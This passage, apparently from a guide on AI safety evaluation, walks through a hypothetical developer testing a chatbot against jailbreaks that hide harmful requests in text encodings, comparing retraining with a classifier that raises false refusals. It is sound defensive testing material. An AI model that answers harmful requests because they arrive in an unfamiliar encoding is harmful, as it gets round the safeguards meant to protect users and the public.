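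Suppose the developer retrains the model on requests in three encodings and tests it without a filter. The attack success rate falls from 40 to 2 per cent on new requests in those encodings, but only from 40 to 25 per cent on the held-out encodings. The retraining has mostly fixed the weakness for the three encodings, but the model still has it for others.

The developer then adds the classifier, which reduces the success rate on the held-out encodings to 3 per cent but raises the share of harmless encoded messages that the chatbot refuses from 1 to 4 per cent. Whether this is acceptable depends on how much harm the attack could cause and how often users send encoded text. A service for programmers might use the classifier only for the most dangerous topics, while a service whose users rarely send encoded text could use it for every topic.

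Even a perfect result on three held-out encodings would be weak evidence about the others. If the attack still worked in a third of unseen encodings, three chosen at random would all appear safe about 30 per cent of the time ((2/3)³). Testing more requests in the same three encodings wouldn't help, so the developer needs to test more encodings. If the developer adds the held-out encodings to the training data, the next test needs new ones.

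The developer records the results for this model version and keeps the tests. When a new version arrives, the developer first repeats the harmless reading test on all 12 encodings, because the new model may read some of the four the old one couldn't. It may answer harmful requests in those encodings even if it passes every earlier jailbreak test.
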